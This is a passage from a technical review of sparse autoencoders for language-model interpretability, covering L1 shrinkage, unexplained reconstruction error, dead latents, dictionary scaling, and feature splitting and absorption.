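An L1 penalty creates some of the error by itself. Suppose that one latent should fire, its dictionary element has length 1 and its correct coefficient is a. Choosing the value z costs (a − z)² + λz. The derivative is zero when −2(a − z) + λ = 0, so the best choice is

z = a − λ/2

Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so the coefficient that minimizes the loss is 2.5 too small. A coefficient that should be 10 becomes 7.5, and one that should be 2 becomes zero.

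Shrinkage is justified in the probabilistic reading of the image model. There, λ is proportional to the noise variance, so shrinking a coefficient allows for the chance that noise produced part of its apparent value. As the noise goes to zero, so does the shrinkage. Activations have no such noise, so the penalty serves only to make the coefficients sparse.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by fixing the dictionary and the set of active latents, then finding the coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the coefficients tended to rise. For TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty, the changes were smaller and showed no upward bias. The corrected coefficients closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two types, so shrinkage isn't the only weakness of the ReLU version.

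Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, are still about 10% shorter than the original activations. Omitting part of the activation could explain this even if the coefficients aren't too small. If the omitted part is perpendicular to the rest and has 19% of the squared length, the reconstruction is 10% shorter because √0.81 = 0.9.

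### What is left over

Engels and colleagues called the reconstruction error "dark matter" and asked how much of it a linear map can predict from the activation x. When a feature is present but the dictionary has no element for it, the error contains that feature's direction. A linear map can compute this part of the error from x, as long as the missing direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

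They collected about 247,000 activations from each of three language models (two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B), fitted the map on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary, it predicted the error vector with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. A second regression predicted the squared length of the error, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. (The figure for the vector is an average over its entries, so, as Shi and colleagues note, it isn't necessarily the share of the total error that the map explains.)

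Shrinkage can't explain this. If the error were just a tenth of the activation x, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and x would be 1, but it was about 0.5.

The map predicted less of the error for wider dictionaries, as one would expect if the predictable part consists largely of features that smaller dictionaries haven't learned. But in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredictable part remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. In other layers it fell somewhat.

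They suggest two sources for the unpredictable part. Activations may contain a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and the autoencoder may introduce mistakes through slightly wrong directions or coefficients. To test whether the two parts of the error differ, they trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is large.

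Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder's coefficients with ones found by gradient pursuit, a search method related to matching pursuit. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part of the error. The one-pass encoder is therefore probably not the main source of that part, although errors in the dictionary's directions could be.

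The division into two parts also depends on assumptions about the data. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial activations, which they made by adding known amounts of noise to an autoencoder's own reconstructions. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for noise in the activation and 0.90 for noise in the reconstruction. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method failed even with no noise.

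Both parts of the error affect the network, including the unpredictable part. Engels and colleagues put the reconstruction back into Gemma 2 9B together with one part of the error at a time. Compared with the reconstruction alone, adding either part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises the loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee later found that the difference disappears if the comparison instead uses the direction from one real activation to another. This comparison is fairer because real activations hardly vary along most random directions, so later layers may never have learned to respond to changes in those directions.

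### Does the error level off?

The error falls as the dictionary grows, but more and more slowly. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained variance with a formula that Shi and colleagues give as

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents and about 60 are active at a time. This comes to 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. However large n becomes, the formula never goes below 18.6%.

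Gao and colleagues had already needed a constant of this kind for GPT-4. With k active latents, their constant is

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

or about 0.20 for k = 32. Their full formula gives an error of about 0.30 for 16 million latents with 32 active, so the constant makes up two thirds of it.

They hadn't expected a constant and suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise. Here "noise" means a component without sparse structure, not random disturbance. As a control, they trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 Small. With a dictionary of size n, the error fell in proportion to n^(−0.04), compared with n^(−0.26) for real GPT-2 activations. Doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 3% for noise and 16% for activations.

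The control also shows why a fitted constant doesn't prove a permanent limit. Suppose the error is the sum of one term that shrinks like the error on GPT-2 activations and another that shrinks like the error on noise. When the dictionary becomes 64 times larger, the first term falls by two thirds and the second by only 15%. Over that range, the second term is easy to mistake for a constant, but it would eventually approach zero.

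No constant above zero can hold for every possible dictionary because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary with an element in every direction could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent. Such a dictionary would be useless, and even approximating it is impractical. If activations were spread evenly over the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, an error below 20% would take more than 10¹²⁰⁰ elements. The fitted constant is therefore an extrapolation, for one training method at a fixed level of sparsity, to dictionaries larger than any yet trained. It may still be a good guide to every dictionary that people will build.

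Such fits also rest on little data. Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, too few to distinguish a constant from a slow decline, so the team could estimate a constant at only six layers. Within each model, the constant was higher where the activations had more dimensions and more curvature.

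They also note that training wasn't increased enough to match dictionary size in this collection, so the widest dictionaries were the furthest from convergence. Insufficient training raises the error at the largest widths, which makes the curve look flatter than it should. The fit by Engels and colleagues relies on dictionaries from the same collection. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the constant would persist at infinite width.

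### Error nodes in circuit tracing

The remainder causes a different problem when researchers try to follow a computation through several layers. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the input. In the cross-layer version, each latent takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.

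Errors at one layer change the input to the next, so they can accumulate. The largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text.)

To study a particular prompt, they add the reconstruction error back at every layer and token, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They then draw a graph of how the parts of the computation influence one another. The errors appear in it as error nodes, which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that an error affected the answer but not what caused the error.

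The replacement score is the share of paths from the input to the output, weighted by strength, that pass only through latents and so avoid these nodes. Shi and colleagues reported a score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents, so 39% of the weighted influence passed through at least one error node. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of latents, scored 0.37.

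Much of this improvement comes from shorter paths. A second score, for single connections rather than whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. If each step avoided an error node with those probabilities, whole paths would do so with probabilities of 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the reported scores. So the cross-layer transcoder is hardly more complete at each step, but its explanations have fewer steps where something can be missing.

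| Reported quantity | What it is a share of | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | Variance of activations at the middle layer | At most 35% |
| Fitted constant, Gemma 2 9B (Engels and colleagues) | Variance of activations at layer 20, extrapolated to infinite width | 18.6% |
| Fitted constant, GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | Variance of rescaled activations late in the model, extrapolated, with 32 active latents | About 20% |
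| Influence through error nodes, 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Weighted paths from input to output | 39% |

These quantities are not comparable. The two fitted constants are similar, but they come from different models, layers, encoders and levels of sparsity. The last row doesn't measure variance, and no formula converts a share of variance into a share of influence, because the network may depend heavily on a direction along which its activations hardly vary.

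### Variance is not importance

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example of such directions. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction in activation space for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation slightly in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later in the text. They calculated this average over a thousand prompts.

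They then computed a vector for each of a set of concepts by recording Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a lens component, which is its best approximation as a sum of 16 lens directions with non-negative weights, and a remainder. The lens component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

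In the main test, they told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they changed the activation to replace its choice with another item, such as soccer with rugby. Swapping only the lens components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainders did so in 5%. Swapping the two words' own lens directions worked in 88%.

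Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same length, so the test compares the effect of equally long changes, not how much each part normally contributes. At its natural size, the lens component is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. In a further experiment, they held the activation's values along the relevant lens directions fixed in all layers. Exchanging the remainders then had no effect, which shows that the lens directions are still essential to this task.

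The method selects directions by their effect on words, so it is also less surprising than it first seems that the lens component controls which word the model outputs. With only the other 93%, the model could still write fluently and interpret its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning, so which part matters more depends on the task.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could therefore explain 93% of the variance of such a vector and still miss nearly everything that determines the model's answer here. It isn't known whether real dictionaries do this. Shi and colleagues note that comparing the directions of dictionary elements with the lens directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did, doesn't test whether reconstructions preserve the lens component.

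Conversely, a sparse autoencoder can use many latents for a direction that has little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues in which the direction of greatest variance at one place in a network had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. Training to preserve the output changes how much each error counts, as whitening a photograph does, but the weighting comes from the network's later layers rather than from a filter the researcher chose.

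## How large are the dictionaries, and why do some latents never fire?

Olshausen and Field's 1996 dictionary had 192 elements for image patches of 256 pixels. Some later models of V1 have four times as many elements as pixels, which would mean about a thousand elements for patches of that size. Braun and colleagues' autoencoder used 593 latents for one unimportant direction, about three times as many as Olshausen and Field had in their whole dictionary.

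Dictionaries for language models soon became much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with only 512 neurons, so the largest had 256 latents per neuron. In 2024, dictionaries reached 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. Both dictionaries are still among the largest publicly described. The cross-layer transcoder of 2025 had 10 million latents, divided among 18 layers.

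Much of the work since then has used many dictionaries of moderate size. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained 131,072 latents on 500 million activations from a model with 8 billion parameters, using a single GPU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 14 GPUs to train dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at three places in every layer of two Qwen3 models. The "millions" in the title is a total across dictionaries. The larger dictionaries for the smaller model alone contain 5.5 million latents across its 28 layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly counts 425,984 latents by combining 26 Gemma Scope dictionaries, one for each layer. Such totals overstate the number of distinct features, because the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next.

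### What size costs

Templeton and colleagues note that, for activations of a given length, training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Memory is also a problem, because each latent has an encoder row and a decoder column. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 1.1 billion weights. A dictionary of 34 million latents would have 275 billion, more than thirty times as many as the model itself.

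Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computation. They expect this relation to break down eventually. If the number of active latents per token stays fixed, each tenfold increase in size more than halves the number of training tokens on which an average latent fires, and training can't fit a latent that has almost no examples.

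Covering a whole model takes many dictionaries, which multiplies the computation needed. According to Shi and colleagues, the more than 400 dictionaries of Gemma Scope required over 20% as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Storing the activations is also often a bottleneck. At two bytes per number, 1.28 billion activations from Llama-3.1-8B fill about 10 terabytes. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested whether researchers could store fewer activations and reuse them. They kept the total number of training presentations fixed and varied the number of distinct activations, so that each one appeared between 1 and 128 times. With 1.28 billion presentations, a dictionary of 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best explained variance with only 20 million distinct activations. A dictionary of 128,000 latents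 needed 160 million. The requirement was about 1,200 distinct activations per latent at every size they tested.

Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of repetition with a formula borrowed from research on language model training. If each of U distinct activations appears R extra times, they are together worth

U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

fresh ones. While R is much smaller than R\*, a repeat is worth nearly as much as a new activation. Beyond that, repeats add little, and the total can never exceed U(1 + R\*). The fitted R\* falls roughly with the square root of dictionary size, so a larger dictionary exhausts a given store of activations after fewer repeats.

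These savings may mean missing rare features, which barely affect explained variance. Learning a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, and accounts for a tenth of the variance when it does, would raise the overall explained variance by about a billionth. If tokens were independent, a feature with probability p would be missing from U activations with probability (1 − p)^U, as Koriagin and colleagues point out. For the feature above, that probability is 82% with 20 million activations and 20% with 160 million. Replaying the activations doesn't help if none of them contains the feature.

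### Why language models need so many latents

A small patch of a photograph can contain edges at various positions, angles and scales, and a few hundred dictionary elements cover these fairly well. Nobody knows how many features a language model can represent. They can include particular people, places, chemical compounds and programming errors, most of which rarely appear in text.

A dictionary needs many latents to cover rare features. Suppose that features have perpendicular directions and the same strength a when they occur. Adding a latent for a feature with frequency p then reduces the average squared error by about pa², so the error is lowest when a dictionary with n latents covers the n most common features. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, the frequency of the rth most common feature is proportional to 1/r, so covering features ten times as rare takes ten times as many latents.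 A rare feature can also get a latent if it is strong enough, but a feature that is a thousand times rarer than another must be about 32 times as strong to reduce the error by the same amount.

Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship in Claude 3 Sonnet between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. Gao and colleagues expected GPT-4 to need a very large dictionary because it can do many things. Among models from the same family, they found that larger ones needed more latents to reach the same error with the same number of latents active.

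Even with enough latents, a dictionary can miss most features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions and the same number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, two standard types of autoencoder recovered the directions of only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

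### How a latent dies

Before the ReLU, a latent with encoder row w and bias b has the score

s = w·(x − b_d) + b

Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. If s is clearly negative, a small change in w or b leaves the output at zero and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The latent's decoder column receives no gradient either, because it is multiplied by the output, which is zero.

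When this happens on every input, the latent is stuck. For example, if a latent has w = (1, 0) and b = −2, and the first entry of x − b_d never exceeds 1.5, then its score never exceeds −0.5 and training cannot change its weights. It can fire again only if b_d, a vector shared by all latents, happens to move far enough.

An L1 penalty helps make latents stop firing. Whenever a latent fires, the penalty pushes its score down with strength λ, while the reconstruction error pushes it up by twice the dot product of the latent's unit-length element and the still unexplained part of the activation. A latent with random starting weights mostly fires on inputs where this dot product is low. Its bias can therefore drop too far for it to fire before training reaches an example of the rare feature it might have learned.

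TopK has no such penalty, but latents outside the top k for an input receive no gradient from it, so a latent can die because the other latents start to score higher. With 16 million latents and 32 active, each token trains about one latent in 500,000.

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same definition. In *ELROND* (2026), which concerns image generators, the autoencoders decompose 50,000 gradients for a single concept, "Monster", and a latent counts as active if it fires on at least one of them.

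| Dictionary | Latents | Share that never fired | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |
| O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-2, standard encoder | 16,896 | 11% | 15,000 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-2, deeper encoder | 16,896 | 22% | 13,200 |
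| *ELROND*, image generator | 2,048 | 27% | 1,497 |
| | 65,536 | 86% | 9,228 |

The dictionary for GPT-4 is half the size of the one for Claude 3 Sonnet but has more latents in use. Dead latents still use memory and, in a standard implementation, computation. Gao and colleagues also found that having many dead latents makes reconstruction substantially worse.

### Reviving dead latents

Bricken and colleagues periodically resampled latents that had not fired for many training steps, resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. A reset latent then fires on at least some inputs, where it can reduce the remaining reconstruction error.

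O'Neill and colleagues also reset dead latents every 15,000 steps, but gave them random directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with a given activation, which may be one reason so many of their latents stayed dead.

Gao and colleagues instead used two other measures. One was to initialize each latent's encoder row to its dictionary element. If the two vectors were unrelated, the latent could fire on an activation and add a direction that the activation didn't contain, and training would then suppress the latent. When they match, a latent that fires at the start of training usually adds a direction that is present in the activation. The encoder and decoder could then diverge during training.

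Their other measure was an auxiliary loss. After the live latents have produced a reconstruction x̂, the remaining error is e = x − x̂. The method picks the dead latents with the highest scores on this input, uses them to form a reconstruction ê of the error, and adds a term proportional to

‖e − ê‖²

to the loss. This gives dead latents a gradient even though they don't contribute to x̂, and it moves them towards whatever the live latents fail to explain. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests, compared with the 7% in their largest autoencoder.

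### Why the problem is milder for images

In sparse coding, the search compares every dictionary element directly with the input, and at each later step with what remains of it. An element that matches well enough gets a non-zero coefficient, whatever happened earlier in training, because it has no separate encoder row or bias that can get stuck.

The main 1996 experiment had a further safeguard in its penalty, log(1 + z²), which is flat at zero. The penalty on a very small coefficient is therefore almost zero, so an element that matches a patch even slightly gets a slightly non-zero coefficient. Olshausen and Field changed each element in proportion to its coefficient times the remaining error, so nearly every patch changed nearly every element at least a little. The |z| penalty lacks this property because it sets weak coefficients exactly to zero.

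Olshausen and Field's rule for keeping the variance of all coefficients equal also helps prevent dictionary elements from going unused. If a coefficient varies too little, the rule shortens its element, so the coefficient must be larger to make the same contribution to the image.

Elements can still fall out of use when the search produces exact zeros. Perrinet (2019), in *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, tested several search methods, including matching pursuit, on patches of outdoor photographs. With all of them, some elements learned faster than others early in training, and the search then selected those elements more often. An element isn't updated when its coefficient is zero, so without some correction the search can end up selecting the same few elements most of the time. The results also got worse as the number of elements grew.

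Perrinet's remedy compares each element's score with that element's own past scores. Suppose that element A usually scores about 10 and now scores 9, while element B usually scores about 1 and now scores 3. Ordinary matching pursuit selects A, but Perrinet's version selects B because 3 is unusually high for B. In the long run, the search selects all elements about equally often. Perrinet took the idea from biology, where several mechanisms regulate the average activity of neurons.

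Equal use is a sensible aim for edges, since an edge is about as likely in one part of a patch as in another. It suits a language model poorly because the things its latents represent vary widely in frequency. If 300 of 34 million latents were active on each token and all were equally common, each would fire about once in 110,000 tokens. Commas appear much more often than that, and most of the people a model can identify appear much less often. Resampling and auxiliary losses require only that each latent be used, not that all be used equally.

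In the GPT-2 comparison, the locally competitive algorithm had no strictly dead elements because the version tested never produced exact zeros. This result is therefore not evidence in favour of iterative search.

### Do dead latents say anything about the network?

Dead latents mostly reflect how the autoencoder was trained. Gao and colleagues' countermeasures can keep almost all of a dictionary's latents alive when most would otherwise die, without changing the model under study. So the 12 million live latents for Claude 3 Sonnet aren't an estimate of how many features its middle layer has. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

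A small share of dead latents does not prove that the network has a feature for each live latent. The auxiliary loss trains latents to fit any remaining error, whether or not that error has a sparse structure.

*ELROND* concludes that most of the extra capacity in a larger dictionary goes unused, because a dictionary 32 times as large had only about six times as many latents in use. This may not mean that the data contains no more directions to learn, since the last doubling of the dictionary still raised the number in use by 41%. A shortage of data could explain much of the result, because with 50,000 inputs and 32 active latents for each, the 65,536 latents could fire only 24 times each on average.

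Some supposedly dead latents may also be working properly. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, and for a feature ten times rarer the chance is 90%. Others may respond to a language or type of document that the sample doesn't include. This matters most for very large dictionaries, since rare features are the main reason for building them.

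If the number of live latents stopped rising as the dictionary grew, despite good countermeasures and plenty of varied data, that would be more informative. The cause could still be a limit of the training method, but we would at least have reason to suspect that the activations had no more sparse structure to find. The GPT-4 dictionary shows no sign of such a plateau, with 93% of its 16 million latents in use.

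## What happens when the dictionary is enlarged?

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same data, the additional elements can represent new things or divide up what the smaller dictionary's elements already represented. A latent that fires regularly therefore doesn't have to represent anything the smaller dictionary missed.

When a dictionary for image patches is enlarged, many of the added elements sample the same kinds of pattern more finely. An edge can have any position, orientation and spatial frequency (fineness of detail), and a finite dictionary can only sample these continuous ranges. But Olshausen reported in 2013 that new kinds of pattern, beyond the usual Gabor-like ones, also appear as the number of elements approaches ten times the number of dimensions.

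### Covering a circle

The slope of a round, blurred spot in a given direction is a simple edge pattern. The pattern at angle θ equals cos θ times the pattern at 0 degrees plus sin θ times the pattern at 90 degrees, so rotating the edge moves the pattern around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. The days of the week also lie on a circle in some language models, and the following calculation applies to both circles.

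Suppose the circle has radius 1, the dictionary has n evenly spaced elements, and the code for each point uses only the nearest one. For a point at an angle φ from that element, the best coefficient is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. All values of φ between −π/n and π/n are equally likely, so the mean squared error is

½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

The error is 5.0% of the squared length for n = 8, 1.3% for n = 16 and 0.3% for n = 32. Each doubling of n cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding elements helps at every size, even though the data never spans more than two dimensions.

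Enlarging the dictionary lowers the L1 penalty even when two elements combine to represent a point, so there is still an incentive to add elements. If n elements are evenly spaced around the unit circle, a point on the circle halfway between two neighbours is an exact weighted sum of both, with coefficients that add up to 1/cos(π/n). This total is 1.41 for n = 4, 1.08 for n = 8 and 1.02 for n = 16.

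The closest match between the two settings comes from InceptionV1, where the dictionary is trained on activations, but the network itself processes photographs. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in this network that each prefer curves at one orientation and fire less as the curve turns away from it. Together, these neurons span all orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers, using eight latents per neuron in the layer that contains the curve detectors. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others preferred orientations between those the neurons prefer.

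This is the result one would expect from the circle, and it shows that a dictionary can sample orientation more finely than the network's own neurons do. But Gorton compared latents with neurons and did not vary the size of the dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sampling gets finer as the dictionary grows.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to represent a curved set of activations, or manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of elements spans the whole curve, and only the coefficients change from point to point. In tiling, each element responds to only one stretch of the curve. A dictionary could capture a circle with four elements, one for each direction along the two axes, or tile it with 16. Once a dictionary has more elements available for a curve than the curve has dimensions, it does not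 have to use the same group for every point.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made by adding points from known manifolds in 128 dimensions, using 512 latents. Capture was best with about four latents active per input. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents fired at each point and each became less specific, which they call dilution. They found a similar mix of capture and tiling in real dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B, all five types of autoencoder they studied needed far more latents for a curve than the number of dimensions it occupies. The ten latents along the curve of character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied are another example.

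Someone inspecting such latents one at a time sees narrow detectors and may not notice the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by which tend to fire together and which exclude each other. On the artificial data, this recovered the original manifolds even when no small set of latents captured them.

### New latents and finer ones

Researchers saw a similar refinement in language models before they could explain it. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting.

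O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this splitting in a different kind of data, vectors that each summarise the abstract of a scientific paper. They trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents and matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the most similar one in a smaller dictionary. Broad topics in the smaller dictionaries split into sub-topics in the larger ones. The number of active latents also rose, from 16 to 32 to 64, so dictionary size may not be the only cause.

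In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to distinguish splitting from the discovery of something new. They add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, they call the latent novel, because it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, they call the latent a reconstruction latent, because the combined dictionary adds the same thing twice. A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

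"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so the paper counts a latent in a larger dictionary as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 latents were novel when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

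Adding all the novel latents reduced the squared error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. Swapping in the reconstruction latents accounts for the rest and also reduces the number of active latents. The division between novel and reconstruction latents isn't sharp, because the similarities form a continuous range. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4.

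### Latents that combine several properties

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. Splitting can't explain this, since a latent split from a broader one should resemble only that broader latent.

Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of colours and shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions, and every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary of six latents can give each property its own latent. A blue square then needs two latents with coefficients of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary of nine latents can instead have one for each combination. A blue square then needs only one latent, which points halfway between "blue" and "square" and has a coefficient of √2, for an L1 penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the larger one has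 the lower loss. But its latents contain no extra information, and colour and shape may be completely independent.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary elements (decoder columns) of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of them active per column, and explained 55% of the variance. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with E. To check such decompositions, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

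The parts also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so large dictionaries seem to contain many combinations of what smaller dictionaries represent separately. But the parts leave 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could be specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues also note that the meta-SAE reconstructs dictionary elements without testing activations or the network's behaviour, so it can't show which units the network uses. A combined latent may even be the right description, because a network that only added separate vectors for colour and shape would face the binding problem.

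### Splitting when there is nothing finer to find

A dictionary can also split when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a case constructed by Makelov and colleagues, in which the data comes from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and points within a cluster differ only by random scatter. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

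Two latents can indicate which cluster a point belongs to but give very little information about where in the cluster it lies, so extra latents can reduce the error by fitting the scatter. The comparison assumes unlimited data, which rules out overfitting to a small sample as the cause. Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The order of two names in a sentence has only two possible values, but at least ten latents together represented it, each firing on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme.

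Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, with an unlimited supply of elements, splitting could continue until the best dictionary needs only one active element for each data point. The argument requires no assumptions about how the data arose. Suppose elements d₁ and d₂ represent a data point with coefficients a and b. A single element in the direction of ad₁ + bd₂ could represent it equally well, with a coefficient of ‖ad₁ + bd₂‖. This is less than a + b whenever d₁ and d₂ point in different directions, so the L1 penalty falls.

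Points in the same direction from the fixed vector b_d can share an element, and points very close to b_d need none. Splitting can therefore stop once every distinct direction in the data has an element. A patch of a photograph and a lower-contrast copy of it share a direction, but few other pairs of patches share exactly the same one, and few pairs of activations from varied text do either. For realistic data, the dictionary is therefore not complete at any practical size.

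### How a general latent falls silent

Splitting does little harm if the narrower latents are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) mention a dictionary with one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lower-case l, which together are equivalent to a single latent for both. They are more concerned about absorption, where the general latent still exists but doesn't fire on some of the examples it should.

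They show how the sparsity penalty causes this. Let w₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and w₂ the direction for the word "short", with both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is w₁ + w₂, because the word has both properties, and the activation for any other S word is w₁. Take a number δ between 0 and 1 and give the autoencoder these two latents:

encoder rows: w₁ − δw₂ and w₂

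dictionary elements: w₁ and w₂ + δw₁

For an ordinary S word, the coefficients are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is w₁. For "short", they are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is exact whatever the value of δ. But if "short" has probability q and the other S words together have probability p, the average L1 penalty is

p + q(2 − δ)

The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the first latent does not activate on "short" and the second latent's element contains both directions. For p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

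The second element gets longer as δ grows, but absorption doesn't depend on the earlier loophole about lengths. If the element's length is fixed at 1, the second coefficient on "short" becomes √(1 + δ²), and the penalty for that word still falls from 2 to 1.41, the same saving as for the blue square.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by training an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent. When the second, more specific feature occurred only with the first, general one, training produced absorption, but the other two latents were still correct. They then let the strength of the general feature vary. The specific latent always adds the same proportion of the general direction, so it can't match this variation by itself. The general latent therefore still fired weakly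 as a correction, which they call partial absorption. Its coefficient was 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1.

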